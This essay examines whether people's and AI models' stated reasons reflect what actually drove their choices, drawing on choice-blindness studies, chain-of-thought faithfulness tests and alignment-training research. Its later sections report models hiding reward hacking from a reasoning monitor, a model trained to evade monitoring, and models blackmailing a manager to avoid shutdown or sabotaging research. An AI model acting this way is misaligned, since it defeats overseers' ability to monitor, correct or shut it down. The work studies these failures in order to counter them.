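*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

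Some of them may have wanted to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson accept. That is less likely in another of their experiments, where 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, word pairs like this raised the share of students who gave the associated answer, here Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, which may well have been partly true.

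People also named influences that had made no difference. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched without the noise.

People who only read a description of an experiment made much the same mistakes as those who took part. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying general theories about what influences people, rather than by remembering what went on in their heads. A rater who writes "this answer is more accurate" may therefore be repeating a common belief about why people prefer answers. That could be why so few of NVIDIA's raters mentioned style.

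Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that sceptics have misread the stocking survey, because it tests whether people know what caused their decision process, not whether they can observe the process. A shopper might correctly report that the last pair felt smoother without knowing that its position made it seem so. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a developer much, because a reward model has to learn what the choice depended on, and the shopper would still name smoothness rather than position.

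### Verdicts before reasons

Moral judgments may be even harder to explain. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argues that people usually reach moral verdicts through quick, automatic intuitions and construct their reasons afterwards. Haidt's best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception and tell nobody. Many people call this wrong because of the risk of birth defects. When reminded of the contraception, they look for another reason, and they often keep the verdict even after they run out of reasons.

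If Haidt is right, rationales are least reliable in the moral cases where developers might most want them. But a quick verdict can still depend on earlier reasoning. An experienced doctor may see at a glance that a dose is dangerous because of something they learned slowly years ago. In Haidt's theory, reasons can also change people's minds, mostly when someone else offers them.

### Explaining a choice they did not make

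The stocking survey showed that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not which individuals it influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect mistaken explanations from individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

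People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. Including swaps they reported noticing only in an interview afterwards, they caught no more than 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to catch. People explained why they had chosen the swapped-in photographs with as much detail and confidence as they explained their real choices. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

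The researchers called this choice blindness, and it isn't limited to faces. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), supermarket shoppers chose between two jams and between two teas, then sampled what they were told was their choice. When it had been swapped for the other option, they noticed no more than a third of the time. People can also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through a wrong action, and that this changed their later preferences.

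### Fifty raters and 200 swaps

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people comparing AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had published for RLHF. After half of these comparisons, a new page showed one answer, told the rater they had chosen it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. The raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

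One question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A rater chose an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the rater praised it for "specific and accurate information".

This was not the usual pattern, though. Wu sorted the explanations by which answer they described.

| What the explanation referred to | Share of swaps | Example |
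|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the rater had chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen answer gave |
| The swapped-in answer | 21.0% | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped-in answer contained |
| Neither in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly fitted the swapped text. More than a third still fitted the original choice, even though the page contradicted it. In those cases, a developer could have spotted the error by comparing the explanation with both answers, but not from the recorded choice alone.

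The 91% figure also overstates how many swaps fooled people. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the explanation explicitly mentioned it, so a rater who suspected a glitch but answered the question anyway counted as not noticing. Forty percent of the raters showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards although they hadn't objected to any of the swaps. The explanation page didn't show the two answers side by side, whereas professional rating tools often do. Fifty people is also a small sample, and AI models first sorted the explanations, although Wu reports manual checks.

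People may also have cared little about the answers. Wu cites an earlier experiment in which researchers reversed people's stated moral and political attitudes, and people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals. A rater probably has less at stake in a stranger's question about Lucifer than in their own moral and political attitudes.

Moreover, the swap came after the rater had clicked, so the training record would have contained the rater's real choice. The experiment shows that people will go along with a false record of their choices, but it doesn't show that records in ordinary RLHF are false, since nobody swaps the answers there.

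Wu tested separately what false records would do, by reversing some of the dataset's labels at random and training reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of them lowered one model's accuracy on new pairs by just 0.9 percentage points. To see why, suppose 90% of people prefer reply A to reply B. After 10% of the labels are reversed, the recorded share is:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The score gap that fits these choices falls from 2.20 to 1.52, but A still scores higher. Random mistakes therefore weaken a reward model's preferences long before reversing them. In Wu's tests, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong in a small model's training data, and 33% in a larger model's.

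Mistakes about close calls did far more damage than mistakes about clear ones. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it intact. Raters are presumably also least sure of their choices in close calls.

### AI judges and false attributions

Developers could use AI judges instead of people, so Wu tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice, and Wu then congratulated it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

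But the models could reread their own explanations, which made their test much easier than the one the people faced. When Wu had the models give only their choice at first, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false attribution 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also did significantly worse without an explanation to reread, but six almost never accepted the false attribution in either version.

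Most of the models switched answers when Wu described their choice correctly but told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The typical model switched 91.4% of the time. It could evidently find its earlier choice in the conversation, so a better memory would not have helped. Newer judges may be steadier, but a developer would have to test them for both faults.

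### Ratings with no opinion behind them

The original choices may not have been reliable either. Wu's raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Some of that disagreement could come from differences in taste, so a better test is whether the same person makes the same choice when asked again.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same chatbot exchange more than once. One person scored the greeting "Hello" and its friendly reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for the same text differed by at least 15 points. In 25 of these, they judged that the text gave no plausible basis for a preference, so they classed the ratings as non-attitudes. In another 14, people seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. For instance, one person's scores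 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model were 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

Small changes in wording had similar effects. In a dataset about harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of requests that meant the same thing. In about 71% of pairs, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

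Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm. It pushed verdicts towards "harmful" because the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is a systematic bias and can't be treated as random noise. The link between consistency and higher scores may partly be an effect of the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

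Consistency checks also miss cases where raters interpret the same word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater can be consistent, and a developer may mistake their different interpretations for different values. Asking the raters what they meant would clear this up, and they could answer without knowing what caused their ratings.

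### Wrong about causes but right about standards

These experiments mostly discredit people's explanations as reports of why they acted. An explanation can still state a reason that the person thinks should count. The shoppers were wrong if they thought quality had determined their choice of stockings, but they would surely still say that quality should determine it, and few would endorse choosing by position.

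A reward model trained on the shoppers' choices alone could learn to favour whatever is on the right. Developers can prevent this by shuffling the order, but shuffling doesn't remove the influence of length, confidence or flattery, which are part of the answers. When such features lead people to choose against their own standards, even an inaccurate explanation can be better evidence of what they would endorse than the choice itself. The rater who praised the answer about Lucifer wanted accurate information but misjudged whether the answer was accurate, so a developer could keep accuracy as the standard and check the facts separately.

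A standard such as accuracy is easy to state, and nearly everyone will say they want it. But developers also need to know how much accuracy someone would give up for a kinder tone, and a reason invented to explain a single choice is poor evidence of that. Repeated choices are often more informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is reasonable to train on, as long as the variation doesn't come from irrelevant features such as the order of the answers.

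### Reasons for other people

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, offer an explanation for why people are so good at defending choices they didn't make. They argue that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments meant to persuade others. If so, someone defending a choice will look for points in its favour and rarely for objections. Objections come from other people, who have no stake in protecting the original choice.

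This suggests that developers should treat a rationale as an argument for someone else to challenge. In Wu's experiment, nobody challenged the rater who praised the second answer about Lucifer. A second rater who saw both answers could have pointed out that Lucifer is not a planet, and the first could then have withdrawn the praise. Neither rater would have needed special insight into the first rater's mind. A judgment that survives such a challenge is also closer to endorsement than one a rater defended only to themselves.

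But Mercier and Sperber also warn that reasoning favours decisions that are easy to justify, which are not always better. A patient who prefers a warmly worded reply may have no argument for it except that they like it. If people had to defend every preference in a debate, that patient might give in to someone who argued that another reply was more accurate, even when both were equally accurate.

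People can also use reasons when no one is arguing with them. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) replies that even if reasoning evolved for argument, it now also supports reflective thinking and important decisions. This matters for feedback on AI because most raters work alone.

### Criteria written before the choice

Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. They then can't fit those criteria to whichever answer they believe they picked, as they can with an explanation written afterwards. If the rater had first written that a good answer should explain where the name "morning star" comes from, the swapped-in answer would have failed that criterion, and the rater would have had a better chance of noticing the swap.

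The closest classic experiments are discouraging, however. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. Both groups then rated the jams. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.11 for the students who had analysed their reasons and 0.55 for the others, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

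Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use. For example, the chunkiness of jam may be easier to put into words than its flavour. In a second experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion, as did those who evaluated every attribute of every course. Evaluating many attributes also made people distinguish less between the options, which is a reason not to give raters long lists of criteria.

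A student is entitled to like a jam that experts don't, though, so agreement with experts is not the same as endorsement. According to The MIT Press Reader, the students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had given. They had also tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have misremembered the first ones. In a follow-up study, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that attitudes formed after thinking about reasons might be better informed and less impulsive, but they still suspect that people often form satisfactory preferences without doing so. That seems likely for jam, but someone who stops to think about medical advice may notice a danger they missed at first.

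The students were also explaining reactions they already had, which is different from setting criteria in advance. Experiments in which people chose between fictional cars described by lists of attributes give more encouraging evidence. Most people chose the car favoured by their own ratings of each attribute's importance, whether they chose at once, after careful thought or after a distracting puzzle. People therefore seem to know something about what matters to them, at least when someone lists the attributes for them. But nobody lists the attributes of a chatbot's answers, and people who rate importance after choosing may adjust their ratings to fit the choice.

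Criteria written in advance can be wrong about causes too, since people who merely predicted the influences in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments made the same mistakes as the participants. But a wrong prediction can still be useful. Suppose the patient writes, before seeing any replies, that medical advice shouldn't depend on how reluctant they sound, and then picks the flattering system's reply. If the developer asked for an explanation only afterwards, the patient might well praise the reply's concern for safety, and nobody would notice a conflict. If the criterion is already written down, the developer can point out the conflict and ask whether the patient wants to keep the criterion or the choice.

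## Do AI systems act on the reasons they state?

People often can't tell what caused their choices, and it can take an elaborate experiment to find out. An AI model is easier to test. Researchers can ask it a question twice, changing one detail the second time, and if the answer changes, check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions that detail.

Developers who train on a model's reasoning need to know whether the model acts on the reasons it states, because they can only reward the text. If the text doesn't faithfully report what produced the answer, rewarding it may improve the text without changing how the model reaches its answers.

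### Planting a hint

In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint that favours a particular wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model answered A the first time and now answers C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would acknowledge it. The faithfulness rate is:

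switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training on outcomes raised the rates a little and then stopped helping. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

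In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. The rates also varied a lot with the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Switches where the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
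|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models were much more likely to acknowledge using a stolen answer than deferring to a professor or to their own supposed earlier answer. This suggests the flattering system would be harder to catch, because going along with a patient's wishes is more like deference than cheating. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

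These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

On the same responses, a second method that relied largely on keywords raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. A keyword search counts a model as acknowledging the hint even if it writes "the professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then finds an argument for C that it would never have made otherwise. The stricter method used another AI model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which is closer to what faithfulness means.

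Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, since each model answered each question only once without a hint. This matters most for the earlier-conversation hint, which produced 650 switches in 5,976 attempts. If 200 of those were due to chance, the faithfulness rate for the rest would be about 51% instead of 35.5%.

### Reasoning that reads well

Developers could instead check whether the reasoning is clear and complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models of the time scored high on both.

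A complete argument for an answer is useful to anyone who wants to check the argument, but the model may have arrived at the answer another way. Emmons and colleagues recommend using their scores alongside tests on models that deliberately evade monitoring.

Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes in it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

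*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step of a solution contributed to the result and tests whether the important steps can be recognised from the text alone. They can be recognised fairly well when the answer is wrong, but hardly at all when it is right. A labeler may therefore be right to approve every step of a correct solution and still not know which steps the answer depended on.

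### Penalising what a model writes

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that reading a model's chain of thought helps to catch reward hacking, which means gaming the score instead of doing the task. They warned that if developers penalise a model for writing down plans to hack, it may stop writing them down but keep hacking.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for a small training run in which this seems to have happened. The run did not contribute to any product. Google's announcement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well.

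According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of its hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, and that hacking rose by 26%, as the signs of it did. The model would have mentioned 89 hacks and left out 11 at the start, then mentioned 80 and left out 46 at the end. The number of hacks visible in the reasoning would have fallen by a tenth even though hacking rose. A developer who counted only hacking terms would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

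Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, because a general drift towards shorter reasoning should have appeared in both runs. However, this is only one small run with one comparison. Even at the end, the model's reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks, so it kept some of its value. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

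Rewards can presumably do the same damage as penalties. If raters reward the flattering system whenever its reasoning discusses safety, it can learn to discuss safety while still giving the advice the patient wants. The risk is smaller when a program can check the claims, as it could in the chess experiment by Kim and colleagues, but no program can check whether a chatbot's advice was based on concern for the patient.

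### Private reasoning and the explanation users see

Many services keep a model's chain of thought private and show users only its reply or a summary of the reasoning. Young searched both the chains of thought and the replies for words connected with the hints. When a hint had changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought on average, but in only 28.6% of replies. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its replies.

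Young suggests that the models systematically suppress this information. But they may have left it out because the prompt asked them to select one option, and a short reply to such a question omits most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who read only the reply would rarely have learned about the hint.

Developers therefore have good reason to treat private reasoning differently from the explanation in the reply. Private reasoning is valuable as evidence, and the Google run suggests that training on it can spoil that evidence. The explanation is part of what the user receives, so developers have to judge it somehow. A rater who sees only the flattering system's reply would probably approve of its explanation about withdrawal, but one who could also see private reasoning about the patient's reluctance would mark the explanation down for leaving that out.

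I think this second arrangement is better, but instead of giving an honest explanation, the system could raise its score by leaving the patient's reluctance out of its private reasoning. Scoring the explanation might change the private reasoning even if the rater never sees it, because the same network writes both texts. I know of no experiment that isolates the effect of rewarding only the explanation shown to users, so developers who do this should repeat the hint tests afterwards.

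Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when told to. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026, but the test didn't exist when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, so nobody knew then how well it could do this.

### Rewarding the link instead of the content

Training can weaken the link between reasoning and answers even when nobody penalises the reasoning. Developers often shorten chains of thought to save money. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found that this removed information a monitor would need. They propose another training stage that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the output that follows, whatever that output is.

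The model writes several chains of thought and outputs for the same prompt. Each chain of thought then earns:

(1 / length of its output) × log(probability of the output after its own reasoning / average probability of that output after all the chains of thought)

Suppose there are four chains of thought, and the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the logarithm is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.3 after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help predict the output. A second term limits how much the model can change its response to a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from developing a private code.

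Anwar and colleagues tried this on a small model that they had trained to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor. The new training raised the share of the model's hacks that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model for longer reasoning instead raised the share caught to just 3.9%. The new method therefore restored part of the link, though the monitor still missed most hacks.

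This feedback on reasoning doesn't depend on anyone liking the reasons, so the model gains nothing by writing admirable ones. But reasoning can predict an answer without explaining it. For example, "I will tell the patient to stay on the drug" perfectly predicts the flattering system's advice but doesn't mention the patient's mood. Anwar and colleagues report that their gains came with more faithful reasoning, so the training apparently did more than make models state their answers early.

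### Scoring moral reasoning

Hint tests mostly use questions with a right answer. Moral dilemmas are harder, because two people can reason well and reach opposite conclusions. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores the reasoning rather than the verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote its rubrics, which contain 23,018 weighted criteria for 1,000 dilemmas.

The researchers had experts write good reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, to check that the criteria did not favour one verdict. The two sets of reasoning scored 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. This is about as close as anyone has come to judging moral reasons separately from outcomes.

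The researchers then scored the reasoning of 14 models on half of the dilemmas. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for weighing considerations against one another. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning omitted the risk that relying on the tutor would weaken students' independent thinking and so hurt their results in the next tournament. A model's scores in mathematics or programming did not predict its score on the dilemmas.

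Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these results make models look worse than they are, because a writer can know about a consideration and still leave it out of an essay on a dilemma. They therefore gave models the experts' task of writing the criteria. Three leading models' criteria covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' points, although the same models' essays had scored around 70%.

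Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the experts' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's own rules allow. Some required a model to make a point in a particular way or to make two points at once. After two AI models rewrote 44% of the criteria to be more general, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

They are right that an essay is a poor test of a model's knowledge. The experts' own reasoning also fell well short of full marks, so a middling score doesn't show that a model reasons worse than a philosopher. But the new criteria are looser, so the new scores may be too generous. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, rose to 89.0 after the rewrite, level with models many times its size. A model with only three billion parameters covered 81.2% of the experts' points when it wrote criteria, so I suspect the judge was lenient about what counted as a match.

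Neither paper shows that the models' moral reasoning determines what they advise. Chiu and colleagues found that scores for the reasoning correlated with scores for the final replies at 0.21, or 0.47 after adjusting for length. With so few models, neither correlation was statistically significant. For the closed models, the scored "reasoning" was usually a summary supplied by the developer. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

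### Principled language and ordinary choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that question by comparing models' stated reasoning with their choices. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. AI judges then classified the answers by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to universal principles.

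The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% of typical human answers. Some models also justified their choices in the language of the top stages, although the choices themselves fitted stages 3 and 4 better. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and suggest that training on human approval teaches models to sound morally mature. Their explanation resembles Millière's argument that preference training produces only shallow dispositions.

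The evidence that models' choices don't match their reasoning is weaker than the label suggests. Across all the models, the two matched fairly well, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mismatch was greatest in a few mid-sized models and smallest in large ones trained to reason. Kohlberg also classified people by their justifications, not their choices, since someone at any stage can favour or oppose stealing the drug, so it is unclear how a choice alone can belong to stage 3 or 4. Kasat and colleagues also admit that Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble what developers reward, so models might score high for that reason alone.

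How faithful a model appears can depend on the test. GPT-OSS-120B had one of the widest gaps between moral language and choices, yet it had the second-highest faithfulness rate in Young's hint tests. A model may acknowledge a planted hint and still produce moral justifications that have little to do with its choices, or one of the two tests may be misleading.

The three papers are compatible. Models seem to know most of the considerations experts would raise but don't always use them in an essay, and some models may choose on other grounds. To find out which considerations affect a model's choice, researchers would have to change them one at a time, as they do in experiments with hints. If a chatbot's advice changes with the patient's mood while its reasoning mentions only safety, its moral language is rhetoric, whatever stage of moral reasoning it resembles.

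### When it helps to judge stated reasons

Some stated reasons are worth judging even if they didn't lead the model to its answer. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how the model found it, and a doctor can check whether a schedule for stopping a drug is safe without knowing why a chatbot recommended it. Feedback on such reasons can improve them directly, as it did for DeepSeek's proofs.

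The chatbot's stated reasons help a developer predict what it will advise the next patient only if those reasons drive the advice. Training that rewards reasons for sounding right can weaken that connection, so feedback on the reasons may become less informative the more a developer uses it. It therefore makes sense to leave some private reasoning out of training and to repeat the hint tests as training goes on. If the reasoning begins to diverge from the behaviour, the developer should stop rewarding the reasoning and judge how the advice changes when the facts do.

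## Does training on reasons carry over to new situations better than training on behaviour?

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will encounter, so they need training that also improves its behaviour in cases the training left out. Explanations ought to help, because a model can use the reason for a rule to detect when the rule no longer fits. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tested versions of this idea on language models, and their results conflict.

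### Blackmail and good advice

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for training that would prevent such behaviour.

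Three tests gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first generated dilemmas much like those in the tests and collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. They then fine-tuned Claude to imitate these transcripts, but the rate fell only to 15%, even though the training dilemmas closely resembled the tests. Selecting transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this reward model was a poor judge of how an AI should behave in such dilemmas.

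Next, the researchers gave the model instructions to follow while it wrote its responses. The best set told it to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instructions before training, so that Claude would learn to respond this way without them. The new responses discussed ethics more, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the new responses cut the rate of misbehaviour to about 3%.

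In the most surprising experiment, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid and wants to let automated defences shut off more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude declines to choose a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests full automation only for measures that are easy to reverse. Nothing in the conversation tempts Claude itself to do wrong.

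| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

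Training on the advice therefore worked as well as training on 28 times as much text modelled on the tests. The model trained on the advice also showed the least misaligned behaviour in a broader automated audit, though the researchers used an older version of the audit.

Anthropic's experience with its commercial models also suggests that training on test-like dilemmas can hide a problem without solving it. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first commercial model Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

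### Did the reasons make the difference?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions". By reasons they mean the explanations Claude gives to users. They switched off Claude's private chain of thought in all of these training examples, so the training did not directly shape it. The result does not show whether Claude acts on the explanations it learned to give.

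The better-reasoned responses were also better in other ways. In one published transcript written without the extra instructions, an AI that inspects ships refuses to sabotage a rival system and gives a brief reason, that doing so "would compromise my integrity". In a transcript written with the instructions, another AI refuses to falsify performance data, cites its opposition to deception, and plans to finish its urgent work, document the problem and object through the proper channels. The second response has a fuller explanation but also a better plan, and a model could learn from either.

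The advice experiment has the same problem. After Claude drafted each response, another copy of Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a long document about how Claude should behave and why. It then rewrote the response to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out a different step, which improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%.

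The drafts were also advice about ethical dilemmas, and Claude had written them under instructions to follow the constitution. They presumably contained many reasons, yet training on them had little effect. Perhaps the reasons have to be good. But the rewriting could also have changed the tone, the thoroughness or the advice itself, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these changes mattered.

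More varied training on behaviour can also carry over to new situations, even without explanations. In a separate experiment, the researchers took ordinary safety training, in which users make harmful requests, and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. The users' requests stayed the same, but the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved somewhat faster.

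Researchers could isolate the effect of reasons by keeping the recommended action and its wording fixed and changing only the explanation that follows. One model would learn from relevant explanations, a second from equally long summaries of the facts, and a third from the recommendations alone. If the first model behaved much better than the other two in new dilemmas, the case for teaching reasons would be far stronger.

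The transcripts suggest what may have changed. A model that chose blackmail called it an "ethical gray area" but went ahead because shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal. After training on advice, a model in the same position considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision. The first model could already recognise the ethical objection, so the training may mainly have given that objection more weight. However, these are selected examples, and a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision.

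The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both much less capable than today's models. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements when they applied the methods to later Claude models, but they have no systematic evidence of how the effect changes as models become more capable.

### Learning two values from the same cheese

A cleaner test keeps the demonstrations identical and changes only what the model has read about the reasons behind them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations about cheese, in which the AI expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

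Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap or because they associate it with America. The conversations fit both explanations, just as choosing a large red box could reflect a preference for size or for colour. Before the fine-tuning, each copy had therefore been trained on a different set of invented documents about its own principles. One set attributed the cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and the other to valuing American things.

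The two copies then generalised differently from the same cheese conversations. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect, so the conversations also contributed.

Li and colleagues call the method model spec midtraining. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its models should behave, and midtraining comes between a model's first training on general text and its fine-tuning on conversations. The model trains on many documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then on demonstrations of the behaviour the spec describes.

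This experiment provides better evidence than the advice study does that stated principles can determine what a model learns from examples. But documents that describe an AI as valuing affordable things include the general principle as well as the reason for it. That principle already covered transport, so the model didn't have to infer what to do about transport from an explanation.

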